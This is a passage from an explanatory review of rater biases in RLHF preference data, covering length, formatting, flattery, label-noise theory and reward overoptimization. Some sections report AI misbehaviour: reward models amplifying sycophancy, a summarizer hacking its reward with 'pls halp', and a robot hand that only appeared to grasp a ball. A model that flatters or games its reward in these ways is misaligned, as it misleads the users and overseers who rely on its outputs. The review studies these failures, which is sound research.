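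In the follow-up, the researchers told the model to look for an overall verdict first and not to give minor complaints too much weight. Accuracy within one point rose from 67% to 69%. With the same instructions, the newer GPT-5.2 reached 67% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 61%. Accuracy varied far more with the kind of text than with the instructions or model. The best version was within one point for 86% of texts with only positive keywords and 44% of those with only negative ones.

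Hong and colleagues conclude that no amount of engineering can close the whole gap, because the text doesn't reveal how a fan weighed the good against the bad. This must be true of some comments, but their experiments don't show how many. They tried two prompts and three models from one company, and never trained a model on the fans' ratings. Even a simple correction would probably help, because when the baseline model guessed 6, the fans' average rating was 7.4. The researchers work for Dimension Labs, which sells the text-analysis platform they used.

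When the model read the same comments again, it gave the same rating 87% of the time and almost never differed by more than a point. This rules out randomness in the model as the main cause of its errors. Nobody asked the fans to rate the same game twice, so their consistency wasn't measured.

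## Which features of an answer raise its ratings

With a list of features written in advance, such as the one behind Prolific's odds ratios, researchers can test only the features they already suspect matter. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds the features in the data. They applied it to seven datasets of preference labels, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

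### Finding features without naming them first

The method turns each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one embedding from the other. The result describes how the two answers differ, but nobody can read it directly. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 numbers, of which about four are non-zero for an average pair. This restriction pushes each of the 32 to represent one recurring kind of difference, called a feature. For example, a feature might be positive when answer A has more headings and lists, negative when B does, and zero when they don't differ in this way.

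A language model names each feature by reading five pairs with especially large values for it and describing what separates the answers. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues kept the feature only if the second model's judgements correlated with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

Raters' choices enter only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

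P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures the feature's association with choices between answers of equal length. Movva and colleagues report each association as the difference in win rate between answers with more of the feature and answers with less. A difference of +19 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and the other wins 40.5%.

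### How much the features explain

A regression on all the features had an average AUC of 0.672 on five of the datasets. A reward model that Movva and colleagues fine-tuned on the same labels reached 0.766. The datasets include LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote between two unnamed models, and Community Alignment, in which people from five countries choose among four answers.

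| Dataset | AUC of the features | AUC of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| Reddit comments | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | 0.587 | 0.789 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two averages correspond to accuracies of about 62% and 70%, on either side of Prolific's 66%.

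The reward model's score of 0.766 is a lower bound on the best possible performance, though Movva and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the maximum. It comes from one model with 3 billion parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters was only 0.1 points more accurate on Community Alignment, so a slightly larger model doesn't help much. More labels or information about the rater might help more.

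Some of the datasets also have easier pairs than others. For Reddit, Movva and colleagues used only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, and for PRISM they compared the best of four answers with the worst.

The features predict choices worst on the helpful-harmless data, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the raters' reasons are hard to put into words. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a regression on features that researchers had named in advance, such as whether an answer is truthful or matches the user's beliefs, predicted 71.3% of held-out choices in the helpful part of that dataset. A reward model with 52 billion parameters predicted about 72%. The AUC of 0.587 for Movva and colleagues' features corresponds to only about 56%. The two studies used different samples, but a likely reason for the gap is that truth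 and agreement depend on the prompt, while Movva and colleagues' features come from the answers alone.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

A dataset can show whether people prefer a feature only if its answers differ in that feature. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, the ratings can't show whether people would have preferred traditional ones, no matter how many raters there are. Movva and colleagues call the consistent differences between a dataset's answers its measurable preferences, and the differences that predict which answer raters choose its expressed preferences. Developers can check the measurable preferences before paying for any ratings, because this requires only the answers.

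PRISM and Community Alignment both asked raters to start conversations guided by their values, but the datasets measure different things. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and on subjects such as abortion they differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model that had to write four answers with diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they give practical steps or advice about mindset.

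Rater preferences can also conflict between datasets. In LMArena, heavy formatting raises an answer's win rate by 19 points and refusing a request lowers it by 31, so an answer that refuses wins about 34% of the time. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the other answer often contained unsafe content. Raters of the helpful-harmless data preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, and going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly also lowered it by 14 points, so these raters didn't favour evasion in general.

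Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset so they could compare the datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in the helpful-harmless data. LMArena's voters favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it, and this was the largest effect in the PRISM data. A developer who combines such datasets trains the reward model on contradictory labels, and the model may suit neither group of raters.

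### Correlation and cause

A feature can predict choices without influencing them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Raters may have been rejecting a digression, since Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. They probably weren't hostile to the environment, since 75% described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model learns the association whatever its cause, so it could penalize the topic even when people ask about it.

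To test for a causal effect, researchers can change one feature and keep the rest of the answer as similar as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because both would carry any other changes that rewriting introduces. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three language-model judges evaluated the same kinds of pairs.

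Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. People could call a tie, which counted as not preferring the version with the feature, whereas a reward model almost always scores one answer higher. The rewriting is also imperfect, because it is hard to make an answer vaguer without removing information.

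### Length

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), early work by Singhal and colleagues found that raters chose longer answers more often, so reward models could learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Newer results point in both directions. Longer answers were slightly less likely to win in Prolific's data, but length had a large effect in an experiment with lawyers.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers compared the answers and preferred the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers might have been choosing by length.

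To find out, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again. The top-quality answer stayed the same, but the language model rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the top-quality one by as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the top-quality answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 1,800. The lawyers chose the top-quality answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

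Yang and colleagues separated the effect of length, L, from everything else that favoured the better answer, Q, by assuming that the reversal changed only the direction of the length effect:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two-thirds of the better answer's original advantage was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 41 points for the fall in win rate. Random error is unlikely to explain the fall, because it would pull the win rate towards 50% in both rounds.

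It is less clear that the lawyers were biased. The language model wrote a new answer instead of padding the old one, so the longer version may have contained more useful analysis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate length bias from substance. They also found no sign in the original comparisons that larger length differences had larger effects. The better answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. Lawyers may have noticed which answer was longer but not by how much, or extra words may have stopped helping beyond a certain point.

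Studies of length have conflicting results partly because they vary different things. A longer summary can cover more of the original, and a longer legal analysis can address more issues, but the longer version in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment mostly added redundant phrases. The same person could reasonably prefer the long legal analysis and dislike the padding. *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out that length bias is more than a spurious correlation, because length changes both how much information an answer contains and how desirable it is.

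The estimated effect of length also depends on what the regression controls for. Formatted answers are often longer, so a regression that omits formatting can attribute the effect of headings and lists to length. If the regression controls for substance, it estimates the effect of extra words that add no substance. That estimate can be negative even if raters usually choose the longer answer.

Ratings may also come from language models instead of people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models that judge answers, compared the models' preference for longer answers with human raters' preference. The preference was 11.3 points stronger in GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 points stronger in Llama 3.3 70B than in people, but about 2 points weaker in Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. A study that uses either of the first two models in place of human raters will overestimate how much people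 like long answers.

### Formatting

In August 2024 LMArena introduced style control, a way to rank models that adjusts for the appearance of their answers. It adds measures of style, such as length and the numbers of headings and lists, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(model A beats model B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ(s_A − s_B))

Here θ is a model's strength, s is the style of its answer and γ is the effect of style on votes. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that controlling for length substantially changed the order of the models. The adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if all answers looked alike. It can underrate a model whose formatting makes difficult material easier to follow.

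The later evidence suggests that people like formatting itself. Movva and colleagues' estimate of +19 points for LMArena already controls for length. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points. In a sample of the data used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, raters chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where the other had none.

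Their rewriting experiment supports a causal effect of lists. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often as people did. People and reward models agreed more closely on lists than on any of the other four features. The experiment used single-sentence English questions, and the effect may be smaller for other kinds, since a list often suits a short factual question better than it suits an essay.

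Movva and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each Community Alignment rater and found that raters differed more over paragraphs versus lists than over any other feature. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. Adjusting the formatting preference to each rater, using up to 16 of that rater's conversations, raised the AUC on the rater's other conversations by up to 1.1 points. The gain is small, but it suggests a stable difference between raters.

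### Flattery

Researchers call a system sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted raters' choices, all else being equal. Raters also favored truthful answers, so a reward model trained on their choices could learn to score a less truthful answer higher if it agrees more with the user.

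Agreement can be appropriate, however, as when a user says that Paris is in France. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In an initial check, the model's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority for 92% of 299 answers. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, leaves out pairs in which both answers agreed with the user equally.

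| Dataset | Chosen answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Chosen answer agrees less | More agreeable answer wins, when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and strongest where agreement is often appropriate, but this holds only for some kinds of claim. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 14.5 percentage points in the helpful-harmless data, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in the helpful-harmless data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.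 Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, who may want support in a quarrel with a friend even when they are in the wrong.

These are correlations, and the more agreeable answer may also be clearer or better informed, since the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models. In the rewriting experiment, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while language-model judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. But the human raters were reading flattery meant for somebody else, which may be less persuasive.

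In live conversations, a sycophantic system flatters the raters themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated a sycophantic system's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic system's, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

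More flattery doesn't always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model, which they used to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement gave correct answers 81.9% of the time when a simulated user pressed it to change its answer, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet participants found it less respectful and less satisfying. The two versions with extra flattery did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, but with only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a modest difference.

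Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants rated a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was instructed to be more sycophantic. The 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to the more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the instructions raised this gap to 59 points.

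Approval may rise with agreement up to a point and then fall, which would explain most of these results. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level people like best. If so, flattery would raise ratings in an experiment that compares a flattering system with a blunt one, but adding flattery to an ordinary model would raise them little or lower them. The task probably matters too, since people talking about their own lives may value feeling understood more than people who need information to make a decision do.

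### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also includes an early experiment on assertiveness. Language models wrote answers in more and less assertive styles, and raters were more likely to overlook factual errors in the more assertive ones. This is a shared bias if raters are supposed to judge accuracy, because the tone affects their judgement of the facts as well as their enjoyment of the answer.

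Movva and colleagues' results suggest that people like confident answers only in some settings. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer gains 8 points. In PRISM, where people often discussed religion and politics, an answer loses 8 points for asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral, but it loses 14 for refusing to express any opinion. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the user's circumstances makes no significant difference.

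The 14-point penalty for uncertainty in the helpful-harmless data is hard to interpret because the feature combines honest replies of "I don't know" to questions nobody can answer with failures to answer easy ones. Raters have good reason to mark down the failures. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model may not learn the distinction and may simply reward answers that express no doubt. Prolific's slightly negative result for answers whose confidence matched the evidence gives this worry some support, although it too is a correlation.

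An experiment could test whether raters reward justified confidence or just a confident tone by varying only how confidently an answer states its claims, with equal numbers of true and false claims. Raters are rewarding justified confidence if they prefer the confident version only when the claim is true, and the tone itself if they prefer it just as much when the claim is false.

### When a feature is a good reason for approval

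A preference for lists is legitimate if raters should judge how useful an answer is to its reader, but it is a shared bias if they should judge only factual accuracy.

A practical test is to hold the intended quality fixed and see whether changing the feature still changes the rating. Maths suits this test because a short answer and a long one can be equally correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on long and short versions of answers to maths questions. Its standard allowed a reward model to take length into account, provided that extra words did not make it prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

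The test is harder to apply when a feature contributes to quality. More detail usually takes more words, so a developer who removes every effect of length may remove a preference for detail too. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also lowered accuracy at predicting raters' choices and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

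An LMArena visitor who asks for something harmful may be fully satisfied to get it and vote against a refusal. That vote accurately records what the visitor wanted, but it is a bad label if the reward model is also supposed to discourage harm. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other questions.

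## What learning theory says about random error and shared bias

Movva and colleagues reversed only labels that involved refusals. Reversing 1,000 labels at random would probably have changed the reward model much less, because random reversals don't favour one kind of answer over another. Learning theory explains when errors in labels cancel out and when a reward model learns them.

### Labels flipped at random

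Suppose a share p of raters would choose answer A over answer B, and each label then flips with probability e, whatever the answers contain. A rater might click the wrong button, for example. A label in favour of A is now either an unflipped choice of A or a flipped choice of B:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If random error flips each label with probability e, the majority's distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.2, a 75% majority becomes a 65% majority. The more popular answer stays ahead as long as e is below one half. At one half, both answers are equally likely, and above it the less popular answer leads.

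Random label flips don't change the order of the learned rewards if there are enough labels and every answer is compared with the same other answers equally often. The Bradley-Terry model then ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, and random flips pull all these shares toward one half by the same factor, which preserves the ranking. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly for tasks such as picking the best of several answers.

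Flips do increase the number of labels needed. In a close pair, the share of n labels that favour A has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. If 55% of raters prefer A, A's lead over an even split reaches two standard errors at about 400 labels. With e = 0.2, the 55% becomes 53%, and reaching two standard errors takes about 1,100 labels. In general, the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², a factor of 2.8 at e = 0.2 and 25 at e = 0.4. A reward model combines information from many similar pairs, so no single pair needs hundreds of labels, but the total grows by roughly the same factor. Clear pairs still need few labels. If all raters prefer A and a fifth of the labels flip, a majority of seven labels is right 97% of the time.

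Flips also compress the reward margins. The table shows what happens with e = 0.2:

| True margin | Raters who choose the better answer | Labels that favour it after flips | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

Even if every rater prefers the same answer, only 80% of the labels favour it, so the log-odds, and therefore the margin, can't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Large margins shrink more than small ones, so a terrible answer scores closer to a mediocre one than it should, though still below it.

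### When the order does not survive

These results require label flips to be unrelated to the content of the answers. Suppose 60% of raters would choose a blunt, accurate answer over a flattering one. If 12% of labels flip at random, the blunt answer still wins 57.6% of the time. If instead a fifth of the raters who would choose the blunt answer switch to the flattering one, and nobody switches the other way, 12% of labels still change, but the blunt answer wins only 48% of the time. The number of wrong labels is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the overall error rate whether the labels still rank the answers in the right order.

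Sun and colleagues assume that raters may make more mistakes on close pairs but are never more likely to choose the worse answer than the better one. They prove that a reward model that reproduces the noisy labels accurately enough must also put most pairs in the right order. But for the proof to cover even half of all pairs, the model has to reproduce more than 98% of the labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reproduced about 72%. A model with that accuracy may still rank answers well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

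Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, measure the effect of reward model error by regret, the true reward lost by choosing the answer the model scores highest instead of the best one. Their upper bound on regret depends on how often the best answer only narrowly beats another. If more data cut the squared error of the learned rewards to a thousandth of its earlier value, the bound would fall to a tenth with no restriction on how often such near-ties occur, and almost to a thousandth if the best answer nearly always won clearly. The theory assumes that the true reward generated the labels, so if raters share a bias, the "true" reward in the theorem already includes it.

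### A bias that more data confirm

Suppose raters judge quality q but add a fixed bonus b for flattery, as some of the evidence on agreement suggests they do. Write f = 1 for a flattering answer and f = 0 for any other. The choices then follow:

P(rater prefers B to A) = σ(q_B − q_A + b(f_B − f_A))

With unlimited data, the learned reward is q + bf, which still includes the bonus b for flattery. If b is 0.4, a flattering answer beats an equally good plain one 60% of the time. More labels make the estimate of b more precise, but they don't remove the bonus. The standard error of the estimate is 0.20 with a hundred such pairs, 0.02 with ten thousand, and 0.002 with a million.

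Random flips don't remove the bias either. At e = 0.2, the bonus for flattery shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24, but the effect of small differences in quality shrinks in the same proportion, so flattery still makes up for the same gap in quality. A developer also can't detect the bias from the labels alone, because the labels would be identical if flattery really made answers better.

### How training amplifies agreement

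In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training affects such a bias. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them.

When the reward r and the penalty β are optimally balanced, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Agreement becomes more common if and only if the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

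A small reward bonus for agreeing with the false belief can have a large effect when β is small. Suppose a system agrees 30% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement in 60% of pairs, so that every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.4 higher than every correction. After training, the system agrees 39% of the time with β = 1, 76% with β = 0.2, and 96% with β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues note that if a system almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little agreement to amplify. Strong training can still make a rare behaviour noticeable. In the same example with β = 0.1, a system that agreed 0.1% of the time before training would agree 5% of the time afterwards.

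If training is weak, the condition is simpler. Agreement increases when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap in reward to the raters. Each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer has log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly and data are unlimited, the average of these log-odds over all pairs equals the gap in average reward.

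If the fit isn't exact, the average log-odds has to be large enough to outweigh the error in the fit. In one example with four answers, the average log-odds favours agreement by 0.32, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07.

### When raters prefer agreement but the reward penalizes it

Even with an exact fit, raters can usually prefer agreement while the learned reward is lower for agreeing answers on average. This can happen because an average of log-odds gives great weight to lopsided choices. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are pleasant and win 70% of their comparisons with corrections. The other 10% endorse something so dangerous that they win one comparison in 10,000. Raters then prefer agreement 63% of the time. But the average log-odds are:

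0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × (−9.21) = −0.16

The learned reward is therefore lower on average for agreement, and weak training makes agreement less common. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist no matter how often raters prefer agreement, as long as they don't always prefer it.

Random error can remove this protection. If a fifth of the labels flip, the pleasant answers win 62% of their comparisons and the dangerous ones 20%. The average log-odds become:

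0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × (−1.39) = +0.30

Weak training now makes agreement more common. The flips have shrunk the strong objections far more than the mild preferences, although the same answer still ranks higher in each pair. Random error can therefore matter even when it leaves the ranking intact, because training also depends on the size of the rewards.

### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, and three public reward models scored them. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correcting answers did on most of the others.

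The researchers then had another system write several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user's error on prompts where the reward model gave agreement a higher score, and reduced it on the others. The system was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

Some of the difference in scores may come from style, because the language model was given different instructions for the agreeing answers and the corrections, and the agreeing ones may have sounded more encouraging. The experiment also started from finished reward models, so it tested whether a bias in the reward grows in training, not how the raters' bias got into those models. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, since they may hold the mistaken belief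 in the prompt, but they didn't test this.

They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the example with a uniform bonus of 0.4, the penalty is exactly 0.4. Using this penalty would require knowing which beliefs are false and having a program that reliably detects agreement. The penalty would also leave the original 30% of agreeing answers in place.

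### Stable differences and the Borda count

A reward model can also misrepresent people who make no mistakes. As in the earlier example of bulleted lists, a 55–45 split in favour of answer A gives a margin of 0.20 whether raters have firm opposite tastes or are all nearly indifferent. The choice of answer matters a great deal to raters with firm tastes but hardly at all to those who are nearly indifferent. Yet in both cases, if the two answers start out equally likely, training with β = 0.05 makes the system give A 98% of the time.

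With more than two answers, the reward follows a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks each option by how many alternatives it beats, averaged over the voters. *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, proves that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts this way. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is.

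The Borda winner can lose to another answer head to head. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% | −0.99 |

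A beats each of the others, but B gets the highest reward. The model predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, when 55% choose A. This may be a good outcome, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 45%. But if the raters had never seen C, the reward model would have put A first. So a developer's choice of which answers to compare can decide which one wins, however many labels she collects.

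*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas in RLHF a language model can produce a vast range of answers, and that range changes as the model trains and developers collect more data.

Borda count can also underweight a minority with a lot at stake, because a choice doesn't record how much it matters to the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper, gives the example of low-income students who badly need information about Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid. The learned reward gives their need too little weight. Suppose an answer is worth 10 points more than the alternative to 20% of people and 1 point less to the other 80%. It is better by 1.2 points on average, but if each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, it wins only about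 42% of comparisons.

The two criteria don't always conflict. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell says that preference learning sometimes recovers the order of the underlying utilities. He also warns that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under Borda count.

### What selection does to the remaining error

Once a reward model is in use, the system favours answers with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, error then accounts for half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean, even for the best-scoring of 100 answers.

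Selection still works in this case. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 answers is 1.77 better than average, compared with 2.51 if the scores had no error. Its score is 3.55 above average, twice the real improvement. Choosing from more answers would bring smaller and smaller gains, but wouldn't make the chosen answer worse.

In practice, optimizing a system against a learned reward model can lower quality, a failure called reward overoptimization. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving their summarizer away from its starting point, the predicted quality of its summaries kept rising, but people liked them more at first and then less. Some of the highest-scoring summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp". *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a larger 2023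 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. As the system moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the distance and then declined.

One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, in which extreme mistakes are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns a score of 10, although its quality is only average, and the rest behave as before:

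| Answers to choose from | Gain in quality without the trick | Chance that a trick is among them | Average gain with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | almost 100% | 0 |

A developer who tested the reward model on a hundred random answers would probably not see the trick, but almost every answer the developer used it to choose from ten thousand would contain it. The penalty β helps only if it is strong enough. With β = 2, about 10% of the trained system's answers would contain the trick, and with β = 1, 89% would.

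Extreme scores can also favour better answers. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward, but a few corrections score extremely well. Weak training increases agreement, but strong training reduces agreement because it favours those few corrections. So the direction of a bias under weak training doesn't always predict its direction under stronger training.

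### A study with a third of the labels changed

Aouad and colleagues examined how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Their theory predicts that it grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the system may move from its starting point. When comparisons are the limiting factor, going from 600 to 300,000 of them raises √log M by only about 40%. If K grows faster than log M, the system risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

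To test this, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the rater and trained smaller reward models on its choices. In one version, the rater always preferred the answer with the higher gold reward. In another, they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the first version. If these flips had been spread evenly across all pairs, close pairs would have needed about nine times as much data, but Bradley-Terry noise falls mostly on pairs where the answers are nearly equal.

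The formula still fitted well. When the smallest reward model chose the best of several answers, the formula explained 95% of the variation in peak gold reward with noisy labels and 99% without noise. This shows only that the gain grew along a similarly shaped curve, which may have been lower with noisy labels. The labels also differed from the gold reward only by chance, so the noise contained no shared bias. Human raters who were wrong just as often could do much more damage if their mistakes favoured the same kinds of answer.

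### Mild loss or serious danger

Some researchers expect rater error to reduce performance slightly and others expect it to cause a catastrophe, but they often have different errors in mind. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best predictor of their ratings must include those errors. He concludes that a powerful system that perfectly learned and maximized the ratings would kill the raters.

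People often point out that neural networks tolerate a lot of label noise. They can learn to recognize handwritten digits even if the training data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. The flip derivation explains why. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the correct digit gets 3 of every 21 labels and each wrong digit gets 2, so the correct one is still the most common. But if enough of the wrong labels for a 7 were 1s, the network would learn to call it a 1.

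The reply is right about random error, but Yudkowsky is talking about shared bias. A network that ignores scattered mistakes will still learn consistent ones, so the digit experiments are no evidence that shared bias is harmless. However, learning a bias does not by itself lead to catastrophe. A reward model that has learned to reward flattery will produce a model that flatters, which is a much smaller problem.

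More of the disagreement is about what strong optimization would find. In 2017, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. More raters watching from the same angle would have been fooled too. People who share Yudkowsky's concern expect more capable systems to find more such tricks, and think training on human text makes it easier for those systems to predict people's weaknesses.

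Some people are less worried because the robot learned from scratch, whereas a language model starts from human writing and is penalized for moving far from it. The penalty discourages threatening or bribing a rater, which would be a large departure, but does little to prevent a convincing answer with a subtle error, which may be close to ordinary text.

The two sides also differ on whether developers will be able to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky worries that people are not on course to solve the problems on the first critical try, though he doesn't claim they are unsolvable in principle. His critics expect developers to find many of the biases in weaker systems, where they can learn from a failure what to fix.

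## Training experiments with corrupted and contested labels

Researchers can measure how much label errors matter by deliberately reversing some training labels. If the reversals are random and labels are plentiful, theory predicts that a reward model will still rank answers correctly but with smaller margins. Real datasets are limited in size, so the model should also lose some accuracy.

### Reversing 30% of the labels

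Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs from four public datasets: the helpful-harmless data, UltraFeedback (labels from GPT-4), LMSYS (votes from Chatbot Arena) and SafeRLHF (about safety). The table shows how much of each reward model's best accuracy remained with 30% of the labels reversed.

| Starting model | Helpful-harmless | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
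|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

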